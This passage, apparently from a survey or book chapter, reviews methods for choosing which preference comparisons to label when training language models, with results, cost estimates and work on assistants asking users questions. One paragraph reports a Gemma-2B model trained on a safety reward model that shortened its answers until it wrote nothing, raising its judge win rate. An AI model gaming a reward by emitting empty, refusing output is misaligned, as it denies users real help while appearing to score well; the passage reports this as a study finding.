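*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* was the first work to report that such rules can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for language models. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses, and a rule chose two of them for labelling. The baseline, passive sampling, used two responses directly from the model. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, and it learned from 32 new labels at a time.

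The labels in the experiment came from a simulated rather than a human rater. This rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It matched human choices in about 75% of held-out comparisons. It sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it gave the same answer to a repeated comparison only 62% of the time.

The language model never changed. In the test of each rule, the reward model picked the best of 100 new responses, and the simulated rater compared that pick with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 passive queries with about a tenth as many labels. Boltzmann exploration also beat passive sampling, but by much less. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, probably because it kept refining the scores of responses that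 already looked poor.

The test suited double Thompson sampling because picking the best of 100 responses depends on scoring the top few correctly, and raters rarely see those few under passive sampling. The simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the results, so the experiment couldn't detect harm from learning that rater's quirks.

Two years later, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the same group at Google DeepMind returned to a form of infomax. The policy, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, now changed after every 64 labels. For each prompt, it wrote 16 responses, and the rule chose the pair whose predicted win probability varied most across an ensemble of 100 networks. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

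This method matched a policy trained in the usual way on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. The rater was again simulated, this time with a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of the gain came from updating the policy continuously, which helped even without the selection rule. The group also projected a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at one million labels, but this projection extends the fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 prompts in the experiment.

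The 2026 comparison didn't test double Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show which rule is better. But continuous updating removes much of infomax's weakness. As the policy improves, it produces fewer responses like D and E, so infomax wastes fewer labels on bad pairs.

### When the policy learns from the chosen pairs

Liu and colleagues had already tested what happens when the policy learns as labels arrive. They argued that double Thompson sampling is the wrong rule for paid raters because it is designed to show two good responses every time. Their method, SEA, uses Thompson sampling only for the first response, then picks as the second whichever candidate makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain. In the example with five responses, the first would be A or B, and the second would be the other one. SEA avoids comparing D with E because one of the two responses must always be plausibly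 the best.

They compared three rules on two measures: the quality of the responses shown during learning, and the quality of the trained policy.

| Rule | Responses shown during learning | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling for both responses | Best | Worst |
| Thompson sampling, then the most uncertain opponent | Middle | Best |
| Most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

Double Thompson sampling therefore suits a service that learns from its users, while SEA's rule suits paid labelling. The last column reverses the earlier ranking of infomax and double Thompson sampling, probably because Liu and colleagues trained their policy directly on the chosen pairs with DPO. Two responses of similar quality give DPO a weak training signal, but the earlier experiment trained only a reward model.

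In the main experiments, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts. The labels came without noise from a reward model, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online DPO with randomly sampled pairs. It also did best when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, although those results were noisier.

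SEA's improvement comes partly from its selection rule and partly from training the policy on extra pairs labeled by its own ensemble, which takes no rater time. In tests on the smallest model, choosing the pairs helped, and training on the ensemble's labels improved the result further. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed language model, as in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. That version stopped improving once the reward model had learned all it could about the fixed model's responses.

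However, the later paper *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that both of the standard bandit rules, infomax and double Thompson sampling, gave worse DPO policies than random pairs. It also found that double Thompson sampling tended to pair responses that were too similar in quality.

### Choosing pairs by DPO's own scores

An ensemble requires extra networks, but DPO already provides a reward estimate through the policy's probabilities, β log(π/π_ref). *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimate to choose pairs. The method can first select prompts for which the policy's responses have high entropy. It then selects for labeling the pairs of responses with the *largest* gap in estimated reward.

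This rule would choose A and C in the example, the pair whose result is least in doubt. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find cases in which the model is confidently wrong, because these produce the biggest corrections. At a gap of 3, DPO gives a label a weight of 0.95 if it contradicts the model's ranking and 0.05 if it matches. At a gap of zero, the weight is 0.5 either way.

The argument works only if the model is overconfident. A well-calibrated model would be wrong about 5% of the time at a gap of 3, so the average weight would be just 0.09. Large gaps also help because the two responses usually differ more, so each label can have a larger effect. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the pairs their rule chose, so the models were probably overconfident enough for the rule to work early in training.

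They tested it on two small models, one with 774 million parameters that wrote positive film reviews and one with 805 million that summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The method chose 128 pairs at a time, and after each batch they retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels so far. The table gives average win rates over nine repeats, against the original model for reviews and against human-written summaries for the Reddit posts.

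| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Score gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing by the score gap improved the win rate by one to six percentage points in these tests. Entropy added little, and Muldrew and colleagues recommended leaving it out because estimating it takes extra computation.

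The gains did not last as models grew. When Liu and colleagues tested the same rule in their own system, it saved many labels at one billion parameters but made almost no difference at 6.9 billion. With GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, the model trained with this rule learned quickly at first and then fell behind ordinary online DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later found no consistent gain in win rate over random choice with newer models.

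### Choosing the prompt as well

In the standard bandit problem, the learner doesn't choose which prompts arrive. A developer who pays raters can also choose which prompts to ask about. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) includes this choice in the problem.

Their rule selects prompts where the quality of the best response is still uncertain. For each prompt, it takes the highest score that any response might have and subtracts the highest score that some response is sure to reach. For A, B and C, B might score as much as 2.6 and A is sure to score at least 1.8, a difference of 0.8. Suppose a second prompt has one response at 5.0 ± 0.1 and two at −2.0 ± 1.0. The large uncertainty about the two bad responses doesn't affect the difference, which is only 5.1 − 4.9 = 0.2, so the rule selects the first prompt.

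After choosing the prompt, the rule compares the response with the highest possible score, here B, to a random one. In the actual method, a response's score is its chance of beating a random response, called its *Borda* score. Because the opponent is random, each result is direct evidence about this chance.

Mehta and colleagues proved a guarantee for the prompt on which the final policy does worst, which is stricter than a guarantee about the average prompt. The policy's shortfall on that prompt shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. The proof assumes that the reward is a smooth function of a known kind. It also uses opponents drawn uniformly from all possible responses, nearly all of which would be gibberish for a language model.

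The practical version draws its opponents from the supervised model, trains the policy with DPO and estimates uncertainty with dropout. In a later version of the paper, the models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the results. The rule usually beat random selection towards the end of training, with gains of up to 13%. However, Mehta and colleagues could run only a few repeats and described the results as noisy.

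One of their datasets contained questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, labelled so that a correct answer ranked above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. With chosen prompts, the policy learned to give no answer somewhat more often when it would have been wrong. It rarely gave no answer under either method, though, because it seldom produced an empty response that the labeller could prefer.

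### Asking only when uncertainty is high enough

The rules so far rank the available queries and select the best ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) instead uses a threshold. Its algorithm, APPO (active proximal policy optimization), takes a pair of responses to each prompt and requests a label only if its uncertainty about their score gap is above the threshold. Otherwise it uses the responses without a label and learns nothing from that round.

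With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its total regret and number of queries are at most

$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{d^2}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{queries} \approx \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here d is the number of features that determine a response's score, such as detail and warmth. Δ is the smallest gap in score between the best response and any worse one, over all prompts. Neither limit grows with the number of prompts, so after enough labels the algorithm can serve users indefinitely without asking for another label or making another mistake.

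APPO sets the threshold, Γ, at about Δ/√d. When its uncertainty is below Γ, its error in estimating the score gap must be smaller than Δ. Every wrong choice scores at least Δ below the best response, so the response APPO picks must be the best one, and skipping the label does no harm.

When uncertainty is above Γ, each label reduces it. Suppose every labelled pair differs by 1 in detail and not at all in warmth. After n labels, the uncertainty about detail is roughly 1/√n, so it falls below Γ after about 1/Γ² labels. With d features, the total number of labels is about d/Γ², which equals d²/Δ².

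With a Δ of 0.1, the formula gives 400 queries for two features and 26 million for a reward model whose last layer has 512 features. These are upper bounds with the constants left out, so a real system might need far fewer labels, but they don't help plan a budget of 50,000 labels.

Several of the assumptions also fail for language models:

- The score must be a weighted sum of known, fixed features. A language model's features are learned, and they change if training updates the whole network.
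- Δ must be greater than zero. A model can change one comma in its best response and produce another that is almost exactly as good, so Δ is close to zero and the limits become enormous.
- The developer must know Δ in advance to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, which would use up labels.
- The algorithm must find the highest-scoring response among all those possible, and a language model can only sample a few.

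Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give a guarantee that includes the KL penalty. Their method directs queries towards the score differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its total regret after T queries grows roughly as T raised to the power (β+1)/(β+2), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the power is 2/3, so a thousand times as many queries would produce about a hundred times the total regret, or a tenth of the average regret per query. This result, too, is for a simplified bandit model with a fixed list of responses.

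Ji and colleagues also made a practical version based on DPO, called ADPO, which uses the gap between DPO's estimated scores in place of a proper measure of uncertainty. If the gap is below 1.5, meaning the predicted win probability is between 0.18 and 0.82, ADPO sends the pair to be labeled. Otherwise it trains on its own prediction as the label. (The formula in the 2024 version has the inequality reversed, but the number of queries rose with the threshold, which fits only this reading.) In the example, ADPO would send A and B to be labeled and label the other two pairs itself. Muldrew and colleagues' rule does the opposite and selects A and C. Neither rule can separate epistemic uncertainty from label noise.

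In the experiment, Ji and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter model and an existing set of 62,000 labelled comparisons, which they describe as human preferences. They measured average scores on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all comparisons | 62,000 | 58.66 |
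| ADPO without its own labels | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO did slightly better than full DPO with about half the labels, but this is weak evidence for its selection rule. Ordinary DPO did almost as well with 35,700 labels as with 62,000, so these tests were not sensitive to the number of labels. ADPO's lead also came entirely from TruthfulQA, where it scored 45.5 against DPO's 41.9. On the other five tests together, it did slightly worse.

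Training on the model's own labels mattered more than choosing which pairs to ask about. When Ji and colleagues left out the pairs the model had labelled itself, the score fell to 58.50, below that of ordinary DPO with fewer labels. They also acknowledge that APPO's guarantees don't apply to ADPO.

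## Whether chosen comparisons beat random ones

Random choice is hard to beat because it takes no extra computation, needs no reward model and covers the available responses evenly. A selection rule has to do better with the same number of labels, and by enough to justify the computation it adds. Two studies from 2026 tested this on language models. Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from choosing comparisons, while Melikidze and colleagues found that the right rule could match random choice with a sixth of the labels.

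### A rule that did not beat random choice

Oh and colleagues trained four models with up to seven billion parameters by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses and learning from the labels. They chose comparisons with Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which selects prompts by entropy and then pairs by the gap in DPO's own scores. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general requests. Judge models, ranging from the small, weak reward model DeBERTa to GPT-5, supplied all the labels. The judge that labelled the pairs also measured how often the trained policy beat its starting point.

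The results cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs each. Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 and the selection rule in 10, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random choice did better in all six combinations with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 itself as the judge on UltraFeedback, the policy trained on random pairs beat its starting model 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the policy trained on chosen pairs, which was no better than skipping preference training.

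The selection rule also slowed each cycle of collecting labels and updating the policy from 9 seconds to 181, because it generates and scores many candidates that it never uses.

The selection rule did best at preserving general ability, which it wasn't designed to do. A policy can raise its win rate with a judge while losing general ability, so Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In one run, Gemma-2B learned from a safety reward model and gave shorter and shorter answers until it wrote nothing, yet its win rate rose above 70% because an empty answer can't do any harm. On the harmlessness task with that judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on the benchmarks under random choice and gained 0.1 under the selection rule. With DeBERTa as judge, it lost 12.4 points under random choice and 0.4 under the rule. Results under random choice varied so much between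 runs that a collapse in one of three runs could account for most of the loss.

The rule didn't reliably stabilize fragile models, though Oh and colleagues suggest it may help. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded five points in three cases with the rule and seven with random choice. But on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as judge, a Llama model lost 9.4 points under the rule and gained 1.1 under random choice.

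The experiments covered only one selection rule and no model above seven billion parameters, and they leave open whether much larger models would behave the same way. The proposed explanation is that a modern model's responses already vary in useful ways, so it learns most of what it can from random pairs. The experiments didn't isolate this effect, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Rules that look for large gaps

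Melikidze and colleagues gave each prompt to 30 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen reward model estimated each response's score and the uncertainty of that score. A selection rule then picked two of the 30 responses, and a judge model, Qwen3-235B, rated each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The response with the higher average became the preferred one. After about 60,000 prompts, the researchers used the comparisons to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

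Their two new rules look for pairs that differ greatly in quality:

- *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a plausible score for every response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest.
- *DeltaUCB* compares one response at the top of its range with another at the bottom of its range, and takes the pair with the biggest gap.

The earlier responses had scores of 2.0 ± 0.2 for A, 1.8 ± 0.8 for B and 0.0 ± 0.3 for C. B could score as much as 2.6 + 0.3 = 2.9 higher than C, which gives a win probability of 0.95. A could score at most 2.5 higher than C, which gives 0.92. DeltaUCB therefore compares B with C. DRTS always takes C as the worse response and pairs it with A about five times in eight and with B otherwise. Infomax and double Thompson sampling would both compare A with B.

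In the table, the quality gap is the average difference between the judge's ratings of the preferred and rejected responses. The policy's gain is an average over four benchmarks, from a starting score of 0.506. The reward model's gain is on RewardBench 2, from a starting score of 0.290.

| Rule | Quality gap | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
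| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Infomax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, no labels | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling found good responses, as intended. Its preferred responses averaged 4.86 out of 5, but its rejected ones averaged 4.58, which left DPO little to learn from. Infomax mostly picked small, older models, because their erratic quality made their scores the most uncertain.

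Choosing 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons with DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better policy than using 60,000 random ones. Much of the gain came from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS still gained more than twice as much as random choice on the other three benchmarks (0.083 against 0.036).

The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the reward models gained an average of 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as random choice in the table. The repeats may have used settings tuned for the policy, which would explain part of the drop. The policy's gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

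Switching from DPO to SimPO, a related algorithm without a reference model, helped the policy trained on random pairs more than switching to DRTS would have. With SimPO, random choice gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181, a difference no larger than the typical variation between runs. However, random choice needed the large dataset to reach its gain.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
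|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses | The policy in training | 30 other models |
| Most successful rule | Entropy, then the largest gap in DPO's scores (the only rule tested) | The best response against the worst, by an ensemble's scores |
| Random baseline | Two of the policy's current responses | Responses from two of the 30 models |
| Labeller | Several judges, weak and strong | One strong judge |
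| Measure | Win rate, plus a check on general ability | Four benchmarks, plus a reward model test |

The source of the responses probably matters most. Melikidze and colleagues reran DRTS with smaller pools of models. The gain was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. Selecting for large gaps requires bad responses to compare with good ones, and strong models rarely write bad ones. When a policy supplies all its own responses, their quality has a similarly narrow range.

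Both studies tested rules that favour large gaps, but they measured the gaps differently. DPO's scores measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The two are identical at the start of training, so every gap is zero and the rule can't rank the comparisons. The small networks behind DRTS and DeltaUCB started with random weights, so their initial scores didn't reflect which responses were good either. But they used embeddings from a reward model that other developers had trained on preferences, which probably helped them learn from few labels. The count of labels saved excludes those used to train that reward model.

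The results also depend on the measure. When the judge that trained a policy scores it against its starting point, anything that judge prefers raises the win rate. Benchmarks are more independent, but Melikidze and colleagues tuned the settings of their selection rules on the same benchmarks they report, and random choice has no such settings to tune.

Still, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Infomax and double Thompson sampling, the standard uncertainty-based rules, also did worse than random choice in the study that supports active selection.

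### Whether labels are the main cost

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) argues for choosing comparisons because extra responses are relatively cheap to generate and human labels are expensive. With human raters, the price gap is wide. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, choosing comparisons added 172 seconds per cycle, a 20-fold slowdown. If a GPU rents for $4 an hour, that time costs about 19 cents, while Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more. The slowdown would be worth the money if it saved one human label per cycle, but in these experiments it saved none.

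Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 GPU hours to generate 30 responses to every prompt and 32 GPU hours to run the selection loop. They used another 600 hours to have the judge rate every response in advance so that they could compare selection rules, but a developer using one rule would need labels only for the chosen pairs.

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 chosen comparisons instead of 60,000 random ones. This requires generating 300,000 responses instead of 120,000, which takes about 60 more GPU hours, and selecting the comparisons takes another five. At $4 an hour, the extra computing costs $260, but the developer needs 50,000 fewer labels. That saves $50,000 if labels cost a dollar each. If they come from a judge model at half a cent each, it saves $250, and the developer roughly breaks even.

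GPU hours don't capture the difficulty of collecting human comparisons in many small rounds. The selection loop updated its estimates after every 64 prompts, so 10,000 comparisons would take 157 rounds. A judge model can answer immediately, but human raters would need a system that continuously sends them new work, which Ziegler and colleagues found so troublesome that they advised against it. Larger batches would be easier to run, but each choice would be less well informed.

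### Whether uncertainty finds useful labels

Gleave and Irving's ensemble did not choose better comparisons than random selection did, and infomax used its labels on erratic models. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) provides better evidence for using uncertainty, which it used to decide which prompts needed an outside label.

In this method, the policy writes 20 responses to a prompt, and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. If they are widely split, the prompt goes to an *oracle*, a source of labels that the method treats as correct. A threshold recalculated for each batch separates the two cases. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the ensemble learns only from the oracle's, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

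Singhal and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical version that sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. Over three runs with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget. The responses all came from the policy in training, as in the study by Oh and colleagues, so using one model's responses doesn't rule out a gain from selection.

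With an eight-billion-parameter model, the method reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2 using 18,300 oracle labels. SEA, the method of Liu and colleagues, matched that rate with 27,300 labels, while ordinary online DPO reached 40.5% with 38,400. These figures come from a single run, and on the smallest model the scores of the three methods that explored actively were too close to rank.

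The oracle was a reward model that always gives the same label to the same comparison. Without label noise, the ensemble's members disagree only because they haven't learned enough, which is the easiest case for a rule that chooses comparisons by uncertainty. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would be noisier. BAL-PM's savings on human summary labels are a better sign that uncertainty can help with real raters, though that experiment tested only the reward model.

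### Whether useful labels make a better policy

Zhao and Jun did not establish how much a better reward model improves the policy, and the results of Melikidze and colleagues show that developers can't assume that it does. Always preferring the large Qwen model's response to the small one's produced the best DPO policy but the worst reward model. A reward model benefits from variety because it has to score many kinds of response, while DPO benefits from a clear contrast because it learns to imitate one response over another.

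The best DPO policy in the comparison used no preference labels, which weakens the usual argument for active learning more than the strong performance of random choice does. When DeltaUCB picks a pair whose result is already 95% certain, the answer adds little information, and the policy improves mainly because the two texts make a good training example. In the assistance game, a question is worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does. DRTS and DeltaUCB succeed largely by choosing pairs that are useful for training, which is a different criterion.

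The fixed pair of Qwen models did worse than random choice under two alternatives to DPO. It gained 0.145 under SimPO, and 0.098 under IPO, where random choice gained 0.123. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in a dataset that only compares the same two models.

A developer can also choose pairs separately for training the reward model and the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* describes a system that asks a rater about the pair with the most uncertain result, which improves the reward model. It then updates the policy partly on other pairs from the same 16 responses, including the highest-scoring against the lowest-scoring, which gives a clear contrast. This separation may be why infomax worked there and failed with DPO, which trains the policy on whatever pair the rater saw. Nobody has tested that explanation by changing only this part of the system.

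### When judge models supply the labels

When a label costs less than a cent, developers have little reason to ration labels. They can have a judge model label every comparison and decide afterwards which ones to train on. Choosing comparisons then saves training time or improves the policy. The scarce resource is now human attention to the cases the judge gets wrong.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts by how much the policy's responses differ in quality. They sample several responses, score them with an existing reward model and calculate

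$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\big(P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

This measure is zero if every response scores the same, and it can't exceed 0.25. It is about 0.09 for A, B and C, with scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0, but would be about 0.001 if C scored 1.9 instead. It uses only the estimated scores, so it doesn't capture epistemic uncertainty.

Guo and colleagues proved that the size of DPO's update on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. Prompts with very low variance therefore can't change the policy much. High-variance prompts may also produce small updates, because the result only sets an upper limit.

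With two models and two datasets, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave a better length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 every time than training on a random half. The difference ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. A reward model with one billion parameters chose prompts about as well as one with eight billion.

Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. The experiment did not test a random 10%, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues explain that they came from a judge model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can discard most machine-labelled comparisons, but only indirect evidence about saving human labelling work.

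*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelling between the policy and an oracle. For each maths or physics problem, the policy writes eight solutions. The method marks a solution with the most common final answer as preferred and one with the least common answer as rejected. If the most common answer appears often enough, the policy trains on this label without any check. The oracle labels the problems with the least agreement among the answers, plus some with strong agreement that look unlike problems the policy has already solved correctly.

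With Llama3-8B, between 83% and 87% of the confident labels that the method sent for checking were wrong. Picking the least consistent of the confident labels instead found errors 70% to 74% of the time. Distance from familiar problems can sometimes expose an error that the policy makes consistently, which a measure of agreement can't do.

The oracle labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

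| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 88.4% |
| Random choice | 34.6% | 93.6% |
| Best of three earlier selection rules | 39.4% | 94.6% |
| CoAct | 43.6% | 94.8% |

For Llama, most of CoAct's lead came from the extra data. Training only on the oracle labels that CoAct's rule requested gave 36.4%, slightly above random choice and below the best earlier rule. Adding the policy's own labels raised this to 41.2%, and adding new problems that the policy wrote raised it to 43.6%. For Qwen, which was already good at these problems, the choice of method hardly mattered, although CoAct led by nearly five points on a harder maths test.

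Xu and colleagues also give a bound that shows when unchecked labels are useful. If a fraction ε of them are wrong, each counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a correct label. With 20% errors, 3,000 labels are equivalent to 1,080 correct ones, and with 40% errors, to only 120. The bound assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't cover a judge's consistent bias.

The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, although the paper refers to human-AI collaboration. Results were similar when GPT-5 judged without them. All the tasks had objective answers, so the experiment is weak evidence for how to divide work between people and judges when the question is which reply someone would prefer.

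### What developers use

No frontier laboratory appears to have published an account of using active selection to train a model it released. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, comes closest. It used 202,000 prompts from an internal collection that the company routinely uses for post-training, and compared selecting the most uncertain pair from 16 responses with selecting a pair at random. Selecting the most uncertain pair worked better, and the networks that measured uncertainty added less than 5% to the model's size. But this was a research experiment on a nine-billion-parameter model with simulated raters, and it left the choice of prompts to future work.

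These companies treat their preference data as a trade secret, so the absence of an account is weak evidence about what they do internally. Developers of open models disclose more and have mostly used fixed recipes. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 drew on pipelines that apply the same selection procedure to every prompt, however uncertain the quality of the responses. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 went further by always pairing a large model with a tiny one, which needs no labels.

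## Asking the user during the task

A rater's label is evidence about what people in general prefer, and training uses it to change how the policy responds to everyone. A user's answer is evidence about what that user wants now. If 60% of the people who type "Shorten this report" want a summary and 40% want the text trimmed, more labels will only make the estimate of that split more precise, but one question can show which of the two this user wants. The answer usually helps with only one task, though, and the question interrupts the user's work.

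### Rewarding what a question leads to

RLHF usually scores each response by itself, so a question looks like an unfinished answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response writes the function immediately, but the function also makes everything lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other response asks about these choices first. A judge model scored the first response higher for helpfulness because it looked more complete. When scored on whether the code worked, both responses got zero, since the first was wrong and the second contained no solution yet.

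The question is worth more if the reward counts what happens next. Wu and colleagues continue the conversation with a simulated user, a language model that knows the goal, and reward a response m by how well the whole conversation goes:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{later turns}}\big[\text{task success} + \text{interactivity} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1)\big].$$

A judge model scores interactivity, and λ sets the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). Looking two turns ahead captured most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation. The table compares results with simulated users for Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained by online DPO.

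| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target text, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

These gains are modest, but the trained model asked for clarification much more often. On a separate test of ambiguous questions, it did so 53% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. It also asked for clarification on 28% of the questions that were already clear, up from 10%.

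Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained assistant than with the original, and they finished 10.4% sooner. The prompted assistant was the slowest because it often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Another participant had to repeat information to the trained assistant.

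### Learning one person's taste from a few comparisons

A user who can't describe what they want may still recognise it. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that relies on this and doesn't change the model. The model writes a pool of responses to the user's request, and the user compares pairs of them until the method can pick one.

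UserAlign describes each response y by an embedding φ(y) and the user's taste by a set of weights w, so that the response's score is w·φ(y). It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights that best fit the user's answers so far, and take the response they score highest, y₁.
2. Look through all the weights that are still plausible, and find the response that could beat y₁ by the most. Call that margin B.
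3. If B is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop and return y₁. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two responses.

$$B = \max_{y,\; w \in \text{plausible}} \; w \cdot \big(\varphi(y) - \varphi(y_1)\big)$$

The earlier scores were 2.0 ± 0.2 for A and 1.8 ± 0.8 for B. If the ranges are independent, B could be up to 0.8 better than A, so the method would ask the user to compare the two. With a tolerance of 1, it would return A without asking.

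Under the Bradley-Terry model, an unexpected answer only makes some weights less likely, so the set of plausible weights shrinks slowly. UserAlign speeds this up by assuming the user never makes a mistake. If the user prefers a response that is one point higher in detail and one point lower in warmth, the method discards every set of weights in which warmth counts more than detail. If each answer halved the remaining possibilities, ten answers would leave about a thousandth of the original possibilities.

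But one careless answer can rule out the user's real taste. If no weights fit all the answers, the method stops and returns the response that fits best. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people's preferences are usually clear and stable during a short task. However, their proof that the method finds a nearly best response covers only the slower version, which allows for mistakes.

Most tests of chosen comparisons on language models have used simulated raters or existing labels, but this experiment used 960 human participants. They asked for either food suggestions, from a pool of 20 responses, or images, from a pool of 40. Half followed their own taste, and the other half played a character described to them. The table shows how often they preferred the final choice to the model's default response.

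| Task and number of comparisons | Own taste, chosen pairs | Own taste, random pairs | Character, chosen pairs | Character, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Food, 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Images, 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Images, 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 81.5% |

A response picked at random from the pool, with no comparisons, won only 42% to 47% of the time, so most of the improvement came from asking the user at all. Choosing the pairs added 1.5 to 11 percentage points. The gain was smallest when people judged images by their own taste, and there it could be due to chance. The number of comparisons was fixed in advance, so the study didn't test the stopping rule with people. Ten comparisons are also a lot of work for one dinner suggestion, and the method starts over with the next request.

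### Questions in the model's own words

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a user answering in words can mention something the assistant had not considered. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their judgements of new cases. Depending on the condition, it invented examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended questions.

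The 388 participants were asked which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4's questions often led to better predictions than descriptions people wrote themselves or labelled examples. Participants also reported less effort and said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. However, GPT-4 was only prompted to ask questions and had not been trained to choose them.

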